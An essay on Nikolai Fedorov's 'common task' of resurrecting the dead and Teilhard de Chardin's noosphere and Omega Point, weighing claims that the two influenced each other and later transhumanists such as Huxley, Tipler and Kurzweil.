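# Nikolai Fedorov, Russian Cosmism and Teilhard de Chardin as Forerunners of Transhumanism and the Singularity

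## What Fedorov and Teilhard each proposed

Transhumanism is the movement to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death, through technology. The technological singularity is a predicted period when greater-than-human intelligence makes technology change too fast and too deeply to foresee. The writers who discuss these ideas are mostly secular, but histories of the ideas often name two Christians as forerunners, the Russian librarian Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) and the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955). Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, call Fedorov a "minor though recurring genealogical reference" in debates about immortality and techno-futurism. Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, makes a larger claim for Teilhard, judging him "almost certainly the first" to discuss technical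 progress accelerating towards a kind of singularity.

To test these claims, we need to know what the two men taught, which is hard to establish. Fedorov published almost nothing, and Teilhard's religious order did not allow his main works to be published while he was alive.

### Fedorov's common task

Fedorov, the illegitimate son of Prince Pavel Gagarin, left a lyceum in Odessa without taking his exams and taught history and geography in provincial schools until 1868. He then moved to Moscow and became a librarian, spending twenty-four years at the Rumiantsev Museum. Medzibrodszky (2014) writes in *N. F. Fedorov's Place in Russian Intellectual History* that he gave his modest salary to the poor, let nobody photograph him, and used a sack containing some of his notes as a pillow. Tolstoy and the philosopher Vladimir Solovyov attended the discussions he held in the catalogue room after hours.

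One reason Fedorov was reluctant to publish was his view that people borrow most of what they write from earlier generations and so have little to claim as their own. After his death, two disciples, Vladimir Kozhevnikov and Nikolai Peterson, published his papers in two volumes as *The Philosophy of the Common Task* (1907 and 1913). The first was marked "Not to be sold" on its cover. The disciples joined fragments, edited heavily and chose the title, although Fedorov never called his ideas a philosophy and preferred "teaching", "project" or "call".

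The common task is a single project in which all living people unite to master nature, abolish death and physically resurrect everyone who has died. A few months before he died, Fedorov wrote that the idea had come to him fifty-two years earlier, which dates it to 1851. In the same text he wrote that nature becomes fully aware and learns to govern itself through human beings, and then "recreates all that she destroyed in her blindness".

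Fedorov begins by claiming that nobody has shown death to be necessary. He called mortality "an inductive conclusion". We infer that we must die because a multitude of fathers have died before us, but no number of past deaths turns the inference into a law. He held that death depends on causes, and that a human being without it would still be human. He named hunger and disease as the causes and traced both to our dependence on nature, which he called blind because it destroys without intending to. Chepurin and Dubilet connect his main work with the great droughts and famines of 1876–1880 and 1889–1891. He applied the same reasoning to volcanoes. In his view, the 1902 eruption on Martinique killed people because scientists did not yet fully understand volcanoes.

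People can study the causes of hunger and contagion and sometimes remove them. Fedorov made the much bigger claim that all causes of death are like this, but he offered little support for it beyond his own confidence. Medzibrodszky remarks that Fedorov never even considered that human reason might fail to tame nature.

Fedorov thought that immortality only from now on would leave a debt unpaid. We receive our lives unearned from our parents, who received theirs the same way. The Russian word *dolg* means both "debt" and "duty", and he used it in both senses at once. Having children does not settle the debt, he argued, since "birth is passing on the debt – not repaying it". The only full repayment is to give the dead their lives back. He even described birth as the seizure of the parents' life, and he wanted people to turn their sexual energy from procreation to the work of re-creation.

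For the same reason, Fedorov rejected the nineteenth-century faith in progress, in which each generation rises above the last and judges it. He wrote that progress is "the true hell" and that the properly human task is to lead its victims out. He also didn't think the living could become immortal first and postpone resurrecting the dead. A translated passage in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection* reads: "for the living immortality is impossible without the resurrection of the dead".

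Fedorov's "regulation of nature," bringing its blind forces under human reason, requires a united humanity, but he thought people stayed divided because they had no common task. He hoped to break this circle by making regulation itself the common task. Fairer distribution could not replace it, because a city with a hundred pounds of bread for a hundred people cannot give each of them two pounds, however it divides the bread. The division he minded most was between the learned, who think without acting, and the unlearned, who act without knowledge. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)* explains, he wanted the unlearned to demand that the learned turn themselves into a temporary task force for the Kingdom of God.

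Fedorov wrote his long essay *Вопрос о братстве, или родстве* ("The Question of Brotherhood, or Kinship") as a note from the unlearned to the learned. In it, he says that villagers once believed they helped to bring back the sun in spring. He argues that a science reformed to serve village life should move from that imaginary control of the sun to real control of the Earth's motion.

The regulation of nature would put an end to dying. Raising the dead is a further step, and here Fedorov relied on a distinction that English lacks. *Voskresenie*, the ordinary church word for resurrection, means a rising that believers await. *Voskreshenie* means the act of raising someone, and Medzibrodszky translates it as "active resurrection". Fedorov complained in the essay on brotherhood that when people forgot their duty to their fathers, resurrection became something to await without working for it,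 and an expression of vengeance and judgement. He believed that Christ's own *voskresenie* began a labour of universal *voskreshenie* that has never stopped. Dobieszewski points to the raising of Lazarus as the model for this labour. Christ's rising remains as far beyond us as creation out of nothing, but the raising of Lazarus restored a man who had ceased to live, and Fedorov believed that the risen Christ calls on people to do this for their ancestors.

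Fedorov held that the prophecy of the Last Judgement was conditional, like Jonah's prophecy against Nineveh, and was meant to improve those who heard it. If humanity carries out the common task, nobody has to go to hell. If it fails, God will raise the dead without human help, sinners will suffer for ever, and the righteous will have to watch. Fedorov thought this outcome dreadful for both groups.

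Fedorov wanted to resurrect the dead bodily. He saw museums, with their skeletons, stuffed animals and dried plants, as a kind of cemetery, and the historian's reconstruction of the past as an imaginary resurrection that changed nothing for the dead. Real resurrection would start from matter. "All matter is the dust of the forefathers", he wrote, and he expected people to find traces of them in its smallest particles, using instruments far finer than existing microscopes. He believed that some of these particles had scattered across the solar system and perhaps to other worlds, so the search would have to extend there too. He explained where the material was and who should collect it, but not how to turn the collected particles into a living person. He left that step to a future science that would include every discipline, as well as religion and art.

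The resurrected dead would need somewhere to live. According to Google Arts & Culture, the reunited families were to populate other planets and spread "divine" life through the universe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also includes colonising the universe among the project's aims.

Partly because of this cosmic reach, writers since the late Soviet period have grouped Fedorov with other thinkers who gave humanity an active role in the cosmos, calling them "Russian cosmists". *Russian Cosmism in the ideas and the people* (Gacheva, 2019) lists Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Vladimir Vernadsky beside him. Tsiolkovsky worked out the theory of rocket flight and planned settlements in space. Vernadsky, a geochemist, described life, and later human thought, as forces that reshape the planet. Religious philosophers such as Solovyov and Sergei Bulgakov added a theology in which people work with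 God to transform the world.

### Teilhard's Omega Point

Teilhard became a priest in 1911, trained as a palaeontologist and did much of his fieldwork in China, where he took part in discovering the Peking Man fossils in 1929. He also wrote steadily on what evolution meant for Christian belief. His Jesuit superiors thought these writings conflicted with Catholic doctrine and forbade him to publish them. The ban was not total, and a scientific journal published his essay *The Formation of the Noosphere* in January 1947. But his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, was not published until 1955, the year he died. The English edition opens with a long summary by the biologist Julian Huxley, who admired the argument but did not agree with all of it.

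Teilhard started with a scale of complexity. A thing is more complex the more elements it has and, just as important, the more numerous and varied the links among them. Matter has become more complex over time, from atoms through molecules and cells to animals with brains, and Teilhard argued that consciousness has increased with it. Steinhart quotes his statement of this law of complexity and consciousness: in every case, "a richer and better organized structure will correspond to the more developed consciousness". Teilhard applied the law even to the simplest matter. He reasoned that minds must have evolved gradually, as bodies did, and so must have evolved from something. He therefore assumed "some sort of psyche in every corpuscle", too faint for us to perceive in a large molecule or anything simpler.

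There is evidence among animals for Teilhard's law linking complexity to consciousness. Applying the law below animals is extrapolation, and Teilhard himself said that consciousness could not be observed at that level. Even for animals, Huxley preferred to call complexity a prerequisite of mental evolution rather than its cause.

Growth along the scale is not smooth, because something new appears at certain thresholds. Birx, in *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, counts these "critical thresholds" among the four ideas on which Teilhard's system rests. The human threshold is reflection, a mind's power to know that it knows. In his essay *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, Teilhard argued that evolution was entering a new phase, because beings who reflect can also join together. In this phase, deliberate invention drives evolution in place of natural selection. Many biologists,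 by contrast, assumed that evolution was largely complete once the human body appeared.

Teilhard called the layer of thought that human minds form around the Earth the noosphere, though who coined the word is disputed. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, the noosphere lies over the biosphere, the layer of living things, much as the biosphere lies over rock. Huxley found the term valuable but vague, since it could mean either thinking people and their relations with one another or the systems of ideas they live in, as fish live in water.

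Teilhard gave a biological and a geometric reason why this layer should draw together. Birds have branched into some 8,500 species, while migration and intermarriage have kept human beings a single species. And because the Earth is a sphere, people and their ideas cannot keep spreading outwards and thinning out, as they would on an endless plain. As the population grows and communications improve, ideas run into one another and have to organise. In *The Phyletic Structure of the Human Group* Teilhard drew human history as a figure with an equator, expanding below the line and compressing above it. Elsewhere he compared the noosphere to a cyclotron, which drives particles round in a spiral until they reach enormous energies.

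Teilhard saw technology as part of this process. He wrote of "a generalized nervous system" that covers the globe, and he gave machines "a constructive part in the creation of a truly collective consciousness". He knew that such language would alarm readers in the 1940s. In his essays, as summarised in *The Future of Mankind* (1959), he insisted that each person has a duty to develop his own personality and that union must come by persuasion, without outside coercion. He held that the right kind of union makes people more themselves. The book closes with the image of an ocean in which each drop will "still be conscious of being itself".

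Teilhard held that pressure of this kind cannot rise forever without a change of state. The same diagram therefore has a lower critical point, where individuals begin to reflect, and an upper one, marked "conjectural", where humanity reflects as a whole. The summary of his essay *From the Pre-Human to the Ultra-Human* describes what happens at the upper point as a passage "by Translation or dematerialization, to another sphere of the Universe", and as humanity's entry into "some sort of trans-humanity". In Teilhard's view, social and technical unity alone will not bring people to this point. Humanity's drive towards what he called Some Thing ahead has to combine with a deeper drive towards Some One above.

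The Some One is Omega. Huxley presents the Omega Point as the final state of human convergence, opposite an Alpha of elementary particles. Teilhard did mean that, but in a 1942 essay he also wrote of an "ultimate centre of personality and consciousness". *The Cosmo-Mystic* quotes the phrase and adds that he identified Omega with the Christ of revelation. In Teilhard's view, evolution converges on Omega but does not create it. He held that Omega already exists, because it unites minds by attracting their love, and something that does not yet exist cannot attract anyone. He also held that it transcends the world, because a centre that belonged to time and space would perish with them.

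The support for these steps is uneven. Fossils and comparative anatomy bear on the rise of complexity, but Teilhard himself called the upper critical point a conjecture, and he believed as a Catholic that Omega is Christ. He acknowledged the difference in a note at the head of *The Formation of the Noosphere*, which says that his biology of the noosphere makes no claim to replace theology, and that it conflicts with Christ's return at the end of time no more than palaeontology conflicts with the Creation. Huxley agreed with him that humanity is converging but went no further. He wrote that it might have been better to think of Omega merely as "a novel state or mode of organisation".

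## Where their writings agree and where they differ

Svetlana Semenova (1941–2014) made the fullest case for putting Fedorov and Teilhard together. She trained in French literature, discovered Fedorov in 1972, edited the first Soviet collection of his writings ten years later, and wrote a long Russian study of Teilhard, *A Pilgrim to the Future* (2009). She called Teilhard's teaching a "striking parallel" to Fedorov's and grouped both under "active evolution". Filosofia's encyclopedia entry *Semenova, Svetlana* quotes her definition of the term as a new stage of development at which humanity takes "the steering wheel of evolution in its own hands", guided by reason and moral sense. In this view, human beings are unfinished and will remake their own nature as well as the world around them.

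Gacheva (2021), in *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's "Universal Mass" and "The Extra-Temple Liturgy"*, continues the argument that her mother, Semenova, began. Gacheva thinks Fedorov and Teilhard resemble each other in type, and that scholars should not look for influence in Fedorov's case.

Both men wrote of humanity as a single agent and thought that war was using up energy humanity needed. Fedorov blamed discord on the lack of a task "great enough to absorb all the energies" that people put into fighting. Teilhard complained that the whole world spent less on a year of pure research than on one capital ship.

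They also agreed that scientific work is religious work, though they had different kinds of science in mind. Teilhard called religion and science two "faces or phases" of one complete act of knowledge. He looked forward to a society in which people give their lives "to be and to know, rather than to possess". Fedorov rejected knowledge for its own sake. Dumsday (2020), in *Sergius Bulgakov's Critique of N. F. Fedorov's Technologized Resurrection*, explains that Fedorov considered this ideal a prejudice of townspeople, whom the peasants shelter from bad harvests. Fedorov wanted scholars to ask "Why do the living die?" instead of asking why things exist.

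Gacheva's best evidence is a pair of texts about worship. Fedorov took "liturgy" in its Greek sense of a common task, and wanted to move the Eucharist, in which bread and wine become Christ's body and blood, out of the church building. The altar would be the whole Earth, which he regarded as the dust of the dead, and light and heat would visibly turn that dust back into the bodies and blood of the dead. Teilhard wrote his *Mass on the World* in 1923, on an expedition to the Ordos desert in China, where he had no bread, wine or altar. He offered God human labour as the bread and human suffering as the wine, and remembered the people in offices, laboratories and factories who believed in progress.

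Both texts extend the sacrament to the whole world and include ordinary work in it. Fedorov puts earlier generations on the altar and expects people to transform them by physical means, while Teilhard offers the efforts of the living and asks God to transform them.

Gacheva also says that both men defended salvation for all. For Fedorov, this depends on humanity completing the common task. Semenova added that it would be absurd to give anyone a perfect body for eternal suffering. The claim is harder to support for Teilhard, who hoped for universal salvation in *The Phenomenon of Man* but did not promise it. He hoped that science would conquer hunger and disease and that the final convergence would be peaceful. He also described a second possibility, closer to traditional ideas of the apocalypse, in which humanity splits over whether to accept Omega and love carries only "a fraction of the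 noosphere" across.

### Six differences

| | Fedorov | Teilhard |
|---|---|---|
| The dead | People to whom the living owe a debt | Persons whom Omega gathers |
| Nature | A blind force to correct | A process already rising towards God |
| Progress | Sons triumphing over fathers | The direction of evolution |
| Who acts | Human beings, as God's instruments | God, drawing the world onwards |
| The body | Flesh that people rebuild | Matter that the mind leaves behind |
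| Space | A home for the resurrected | A possibility too remote to pursue |

Most of these differences follow from what each man believed about the dead. Fedorov wanted people to grieve for their fathers instead of taking pride in their exploits, because those who grieved would "perceive the Earth as a graveyard". According to Chepurin and Dubilet, when he wrote about peasants losing their land to industry, he objected to their poverty but even more to the separation of children from the ashes of their ancestors.

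Teilhard believed that the human dead are preserved. He thought that when an animal dies its inner energy sinks back into matter, while a human being's escapes and turns towards Omega. He called the universe "a collector and conservator" of persons. He had no observations to support this. He argued that thinking beings could not go on acting if everything they achieved would perish, so something imperishable must exist. This argument shows at most that people need to believe in something imperishable.

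Neither Fedorov nor Teilhard was willing to accept death. Teilhard complained that secular creeds of progress "do not definitely eliminate death". Fedorov shared this complaint and concluded that people must abolish death, while Teilhard concluded that a centre beyond death's reach must already exist.

Fedorov and Teilhard are closer in their views of nature than the table suggests. Fedorov called it a "death-bearing force", but he also described the common task as "natural, created in us by nature itself". Teilhard mocked "the so-called infallibility of nature" and wanted people to improve on it. He called for "a nobly human form of eugenics" to replace natural selection, a proposal few of his admirers would now defend.

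Fedorov and Teilhard disagreed about whether humanity was certain to reach its goal. Teilhard accepted that a comet or a war could in theory end humanity early, but he was sure that neither would. He argued that thought had arisen only once on Earth and that losing it would make the universe absurd, so humanity must succeed "not necessarily, doubtless, but infallibly". This argument assumes that the universe is not absurd, which a sceptic would ask him to prove. Fedorov, by contrast, thought people could fail at the common task.

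Fedorov called progress "the true hell" because it lives off earlier generations. He also called it "generational egoism" and wrote that it makes ancestors defendants and their descendants judges. In his view, people who believed in progress had copied it from blind nature, where the young displace the old. Fedorov's whole project rests on denying that anyone can be replaced, and he could have used a sentence from Teilhard's book as an example of the view he opposed. Teilhard writes that when an individual dies, "another is always there to replace him", so the loss is not irreparable. But Teilhard meant only that life as a whole continues, and he believed that the dead person survives.

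Fedorov and Teilhard both gave God and human beings a part in the outcome, but Fedorov gave human beings more of the work. He wrote that a general resurrection did not follow Christ's because "it has to be the conscious work of the human race", which people carry out as "the tools of Christ". Teilhard wrote of a "Prime Mover ahead" and of "a divine focus of mind" that draws the world onward. In his view, people can help or refuse, but they are responding to an attraction that was there before them. The two men differed in a similar way on entropy, the tendency of usable energy to run down. Gacheva describes Fedorov's human being as a fighter against it, whereas Teilhard thought that consciousness escapes from it.

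Fedorov wanted to physically resurrect the dead. He told materialists, "reassemble the machine and consciousness will return to it", although Dumsday points out that he was using their own view against them and did not share it. He also expected people to acquire new organs at will. Teilhard thought that human bodies had almost stopped evolving and that the brain might have reached its limits. He wrote that at the end the mind detaches itself "from its material matrix".

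Fedorov wanted humans to develop new organs partly so that they could live beyond the Earth. He speculated that God had meant the first humans to develop bodies fit for every environment, but that they chose pleasure instead, which left the Earth "an isolated planet". Teilhard considered both travel to other inhabited planets and mental contact with them. He set both aside because he thought the human body was too closely adapted to the Earth and two thinking species were unlikely to reach comparable stages at the same time. He expected humanity to find its way out "without need to leave or overflow the earth", and he thought the isolation that Fedorov blamed on human failure helped press minds together.

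### A peasant who died in 1600

Fedorov almost always writes about fathers, but the common task covers all the dead. It would include, for example, a peasant woman who died in a Russian village in 1600.

In Fedorov's system, a woman who died more than four centuries ago is still dead. Her remains are in the soil, though some particles may have left the Earth. To bring her back, the living must stop fighting one another, use science to overcome death, learn to control the forces that killed her, find what is left of her and rebuild her. Semenova described resurrection as children giving birth to their parents, which suggests that each generation would resurrect the one before it, and the woman's own children would resurrect her. If she had no children, humanity as a whole would still have a duty to resurrect her. She would return in a body, perhaps an improved one, and might live on another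 planet. If the living never resurrect her, God will raise her for the Last Judgement.

Some of her particles have since passed through crops and animals into other people, who also need bodies. Semenova thought it unnecessary to gather every original atom, but her reasons depend on the soul.

In Teilhard's system, the decisive event for a woman who died in 1600 was her death, when her consciousness left her body and turned towards Omega without help from her descendants. Teilhard allowed only one point of final emergence for everyone, at the end of the world, when the noosphere converges. The living help to bring about this convergence, in which she will share, by doing research, uniting and loving one another. But they have no task that concerns her in particular. Nobody has to look for her remains, and her body has no further role in *The Phenomenon of Man*.

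In 2022 Ilya Aleksandrov, a critic of Semenova, pointed out that Teilhard's thought includes no duty for children to resurrect their parents. The example of the peasant shows that he is right, but how much this weakens the parallel between Fedorov and Teilhard depends on what the parallel is meant to cover. Semenova's definition of active evolution does not mention the dead. A thinker can want humanity to steer evolution without wanting to resurrect anyone, so both men still fit her definition.

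The parallel fails if it is meant to show that the two doctrines are alike. Fedorov's duty to the dead is why he rejects progress and immortality for the living alone, and it is a large part of his reason for settling other planets. Without it, his programme would be one of unity and scientific control whose benefits go to the latest generation, which he condemned. Semenova cannot easily treat the duty as a detail either, since Aleksandrov notes in *The concept of Russian cosmism by S. G. Semenova* that for her the central idea of cosmism was complete victory over death. Teilhard believed in that victory but did not think that people had to achieve it.

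### Can human work do what only God can do?

Fedorov's Orthodox readers had a different worry, which Bulgakov set out in *Unfading Light* (1917). He considered Fedorov "a deeply faithful Christian", and Dumsday calls his critique sympathetic, but it is also severe. Bulgakov complained that Fedorov had never made clear whether death is the breakdown of a human machine or the separation of a person's spirit and body. He argued that the project fails in both cases.

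If we are machines, the sons might collect every atom of their father and build a perfect likeness that even believes it is him. Bulgakov replied that resurrection requires "numerical identity", meaning that the very same life resumes after an interruption. Without it, the sons have only made what he called "automatically moving dolls". Frank Tipler's later idea of resurrection by computer faces the same difficulty. If we are spirit and body, technique can work only on the body. It cannot call the spirit back, and the spirit cannot return by its own power. Bulgakov believed that the soul can return only to the transfigured body that God will give it.

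Bulgakov also rejected Fedorov's use of Lazarus as a model for resurrection. Jesus said that Lazarus had "fallen asleep", which Bulgakov took to mean that soul and body had not finally separated. And Lazarus returned to ordinary life, which is much less than Christianity promises.

Fedorov answered the charge of presumption by arguing that we do not know what death is, so the proud people are those who declare it beyond human power. Our ignorance is a fair reason to keep investigating, but it gives us no reason to think that the rebuilt peasant would be the woman who died.

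Semenova tried to fill the gap. She cited Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop who thought that the soul might stay with each particle of the body. She also suggested that a "biological field" or human memory could preserve enough information to restore a person. The idea of such a field comes from parapsychology and has no good evidence to support it. Any appeal to information also faces Bulgakov's objection, because a perfect record would let someone make a perfect copy. Gregory's idea deals better with identity, but Filosofia notes that it fits badly with Fedorov, who gave the initiative to the descendants and not to the souls of the dead.

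Bulgakov later softened his position. Gacheva reports that by 1933 he was ready to admit that God might allow people to take part in the work of resurrection if history turned to God's ways.

Two public disputes had already dealt with some of these questions. In 1912 the philosopher Prince Evgenii Trubetskoy wrote that Solovyov had shared Fedorov's goal but doubted his methods. Fedorov's disciple Peterson protested, and the two men went on to argue about whether Fedorov was a Christian thinker. Medzibrodszky reconstructs the dispute from their articles and letters. Trubetskoy described Fedorov's ideas as dreams of "resurrection without transfiguration", in which people return just as they were. Peterson answered in a private letter that transfiguration was indeed unnecessary and that he saw no problem with this. Trubetskoy replied that if he had to choose between Fedorov and the Gospel, he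 would choose the Gospel.

Peterson probably conceded too much. Kozhevnikov, the other disciple, told him that he too would choose the Gospel, but blamed him for forcing the choice on a man who was not hostile. Later editors of the letters dismissed Peterson's concession as his own "fantasy". Fedorov's remarks about new organs support the editors, since a person who comes back with a body fit for any planet has changed. But people would make this change themselves, whereas Trubetskoy meant a change that God makes.

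Sergei Golovanenko, a young theologian, pressed this point in a series of articles between 1913 and 1915. The rector of the Moscow Theological Academy had at first kept his work out of its journal on the ground that Fedorov's teaching was not Orthodox. Golovanenko argued that active resurrection is "recreation" and not creation, because it only recombines what already exists. He wrote that Fedorov could not have talked of defeating death by natural science if he had felt the difference in quality between body and soul, and between death and life. Golovanenko also defended the resurrection that believers await. Fedorov thought that accepting it was idleness, but Golovanenko held that it answers "the deepest thirst for salvation". Peterson's pamphlet in reply stressed Fedorov's personal piety, which nobody had denied.

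Two émigré historians stated the opposing views most clearly. Georges Florovsky said that nothing in Fedorov's teaching would change if he left God out. Vasilii Zenkovsky replied that Fedorov believed Christ had already brought the power of salvation into the world, so people who work with it do not work alone. Zenkovsky describes Fedorov's intentions more accurately. But Semenova, Fedorov's most devoted modern advocate, conceded much of Florovsky's point when she wrote that the common task would make sense even if there were no God.

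This is not true of Teilhard, whose universe needs an Omega that already exists to draw it onwards. Bulgakov's question about technique does not apply to him either, because nobody in his system tries to rebuild the dead. The problem of copies does not arise, since the peasant's own consciousness is supposed to have survived.

Teilhard can also be criticised from Bulgakov's position that a human being is spirit and body together and that death separates them unnaturally. *The Phenomenon of Man* ends with mind separating from matter and presents this as fulfilment. Trubetskoy accused Fedorov of wanting resurrection without transfiguration, and a reader who knew only this book could accuse Teilhard of the reverse. But Gacheva cites a later text in which he gives the body a larger role, saying that the Eucharist acts physically on those who receive it and renews their bodies as well as their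 spirits.

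## What the documents show about influence

People can reach similar ideas independently, so we can't tell from the parallels Semenova found between Fedorov and Teilhard whether Teilhard learned from Fedorov. We would need a letter or a citation, or at least some sign that Teilhard could have come across Fedorov's work.

### Could Teilhard have known about Fedorov?

Fedorov's writings were rare even in Russia, and *Nikolaj Fedorov* (Hagemeister 1989) gives their history. The first volume is dated 1906 but came out in April 1907 in Verny (now Almaty, Kazakhstan). His disciples printed 480 copies, sent them to libraries and learned societies, and offered the few left over free to anyone who asked. They also waived all copyright and urged readers to spread the contents however they could. The second volume followed in Moscow in 1913. *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of 'Russian Cosmism'* (Siddiqi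 2016) says that this volume was not for sale either, but Hagemeister found press advertisements offering it for 2.50 roubles. Kozhevnikov had a third volume ready for the printer in 1916, but wartime inflation and then the revolution prevented its publication. Its manuscripts came to light only in the 1970s, when the widow of Peterson's son gave the family papers to the Lenin Library.

Outside Russia there was even less to read. Nikolai Setnitsky, an economist and follower of Fedorov, reissued about a third of the first volume in Harbin, in north-eastern China, between 1928 and 1930. Nothing connects Teilhard with this edition, although he was working in China at the time. Setnitsky also placed extracts in Russian émigré journals in western Europe between 1928 and 1933. Both the edition and the extracts were in Russian. The 804-page *Philosophie de l'oeuvre commune* came out in 2021, sixty-six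 years after Teilhard's death. Françoise Lesourd, who worked on it, describes it as the first publication of Fedorov's book in France.

Teilhard could still have heard about Fedorov from someone else, most likely Nikolai Berdyaev, a Russian philosopher exiled near Paris who had a strong interest in Fedorov. Gacheva cites the émigré writer Vladimir Varshavsky, who reported in a 1982 book that Berdyaev had met Teilhard. She thinks they probably met in the 1930s, when Teilhard came back from China several times and gave talks in private houses, while friends passed round copies of his banned essays. Varshavsky added that Teilhard was interested in Orthodox thinkers, but gave the Greek Church Fathers, especially Irenaeus, as examples.

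Gacheva concludes that Teilhard did not know the work of the Russian religious thinkers, although she would have good reason to welcome a link between them. Hagemeister devotes several chapters to Fedorov's émigré readers in Paris and Prague and does not mention Teilhard. No known document, then, shows that Teilhard encountered Fedorov's ideas. Berdyaev may have mentioned Fedorov to him over dinner, but nobody knows what the two men talked about, so this possibility is not evidence of influence.

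### Vernadsky and the noosphere

Vernadsky is sometimes proposed as a link between Fedorov and Teilhard, because he was a Russian "cosmist" who lectured in Paris and, like Teilhard, used the word "noosphere". His lectures on geochemistry, given at the Sorbonne in 1922–23 and published in French in 1924, treated the biosphere as a geological force. Writers often say that Teilhard and his friend Édouard Le Roy, a philosopher and mathematician, attended them. Teilhard could have heard only some of the lectures, because he sailed for China in April 1923.

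The word "noosphere" came from Teilhard and Le Roy. Gacheva, following Semenova, writes that it came up in their weekly Wednesday meetings at Le Roy's home, where they discussed how to reconcile evolution with the six days of Creation. Teilhard used it in his essay *Hominization* in 1925. Le Roy then presented their shared ideas in lectures in 1927–28 and in a book. He named Teilhard as their co-author but kept these mentions to a minimum at Teilhard's request. Teilhard later believed that he had coined the word himself and that Le Roy had launched it. Nobody is likely to settle who coined it, since it arose in private conversation.

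Vernadsky did not claim to have coined the word "noosphere." In 1936 he wrote to the geologist Boris Lichkov that he accepted Le Roy's idea of the noosphere, which he thought extended his own concept of the biosphere. In *The Biosphere and the Noösphere*, published in *American Scientist* in 1945, he wrote that Le Roy had started from Vernadsky's own biogeochemistry and had worked out the noosphere with Teilhard.

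The dispute over who borrowed from whom is therefore smaller than it looks. By Vernadsky's own account, Le Roy took a scientific picture of the biosphere from him, and he took the word "noosphere" from Le Roy. Teilhard's debt to Vernadsky is less certain, because Teilhard knew the work of the geologist Eduard Suess, who had introduced the word "biosphere" in 1875. Vernadsky also meant something different from Teilhard by "noosphere". He meant a state of the biosphere in which human thought and labour have become a geological force, and his concept did not include Teilhard's Omega Point.

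None of this connects Fedorov to Teilhard. Siddiqi thinks Vernadsky, the possible link between them, had probably never heard of Fedorov.

### From Teilhard to Huxley and Tipler

Teilhard's links with later writers are much better documented. He met Julian Huxley in Paris in 1946, when Huxley was setting up UNESCO, and they became friends. Huxley later helped popularize the word "transhumanism", using it in a 1951 lecture and as the title of a 1957 essay. Teilhard had written of "some sort of trans-humanity" in an essay dated 1950. The dates make borrowing plausible, but they don't show who borrowed from whom.

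Huxley's introduction to *The Phenomenon of Man* suggests that he did not get his main ideas from Teilhard. He wrote that the two had been following parallel roads since their twenties, and that by 1913 he already saw human and biological evolution as two phases of one process. Friendship with Teilhard may have encouraged Huxley and affected his vocabulary, but he already believed that humanity should direct its own evolution.

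The second line of influence is through physics. In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), John Barrow and Frank Tipler discussed Teilhard at length and used his term "Omega Point" for a physical end state of the universe. In their model, as Steinhart describes it, life spreads from the Earth until it fills half the universe, which then begins to contract towards a Big Crunch. The contraction supplies more and more energy for computing, and at the last moment the universe becomes an infinitely powerful computer. Barrow and Tipler also proposed a "Final Anthropic Principle", which states that intelligent information-processing must arise and will then never die out. In 1988 Tipler defended this principle partly by arguing that it is beautiful and that beautiful postulates are more likely to be correct, an argument Steinhart calls "very weak".

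Tipler went on to argue in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) that computers in the far future would raise the dead. Physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, and he estimated that about 10^45 bits are enough to describe a human being completely. The number of possible human beings is therefore enormous but finite, and a computer whose power grew without limit would eventually be able to run an exact emulation of every one of them. These would include everyone who had ever lived, so the computer could resurrect people even if no record of them survived. Tipler thought that a perfect emulation would be the person and not just a copy. He also argued that the emulated dead would live for ever in their own experience, because the computer would process an infinite number of thoughts before the Big Crunch.

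Tipler thus combined Teilhard's term with an aim close to Fedorov's. The peasant who died in 1600 would come back without anyone having to look for her dust. But so would every possible person who never lived, which is very different from Fedorov's idea of children repaying a debt to particular parents.

The shared aim does not show that Tipler knew of Fedorov, and without a citation the link between them has no support. Steinhart traces the theory from Teilhard to Barrow and Tipler without any Russian source. Tipler did not need one, since he could find the resurrection of the dead in ordinary Christian doctrine, as Fedorov had.

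Tipler's model works only if the universe collapses. In 1998 two teams of astronomers studying distant supernovae reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If this continues, there will be no Big Crunch, and the energy the computer needs will thin out instead of building up. Distant regions will also lose contact with one another, so they cannot work as one machine. Steinhart concludes that the evidence appears to refute the theory. Tipler has replied that future life could reverse the expansion by annihilating ordinary matter, but no experiment has observed the process this would require.

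According to Steinhart, many transhumanists, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, took up ideas from Barrow and Tipler. Moravec also proposed scanning human brains and running them as programs. The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds a weaker version, in which evolution moves towards "our conception of God" but never reaches it. His version doesn't depend on a Big Crunch, because he expects intelligence to become powerful enough to decide the fate of the universe. Steinhart adds that many transhumanists work within Teilhard's framework without knowing where it came from.

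This last claim is hard to test, since a writer who doesn't know a source cannot cite it. Steinhart also replaces Teilhard's "consciousness" with "computation" and sorts Teilhard's stages of evolution into Kurzweil's six epochs. He is open about doing this, but part of the resemblance comes from his own translation. Teilhard's influence on Barrow and Tipler is well established because they discussed him by name. His influence on Kurzweil is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly resemblance.

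### Fedorov and the Soviet space programme

A 2011 BBC documentary credited Fedorov with setting Russians on course for Yuri Gagarin's flight. The usual argument is that Fedorov inspired the young Tsiolkovsky, who inspired the engineers. Siddiqi checked both claims.

Tsiolkovsky studied in Moscow as a teenager between 1873 and 1876 and used the Chertkov Library, where Fedorov worked. His autobiography, published in 1939 after his death, says that he "met" Fedorov there. Later writers turned this into a friendship in which the librarian taught the boy about space travel. But Siddiqi found that Tsiolkovsky's pencil manuscript says only that he "noticed" Fedorov. The manuscript strongly implies that they never spoke. Tsiolkovsky does not mention Fedorov in his other writings, and he credited Jules Verne with giving him the idea of using rockets to explore space.

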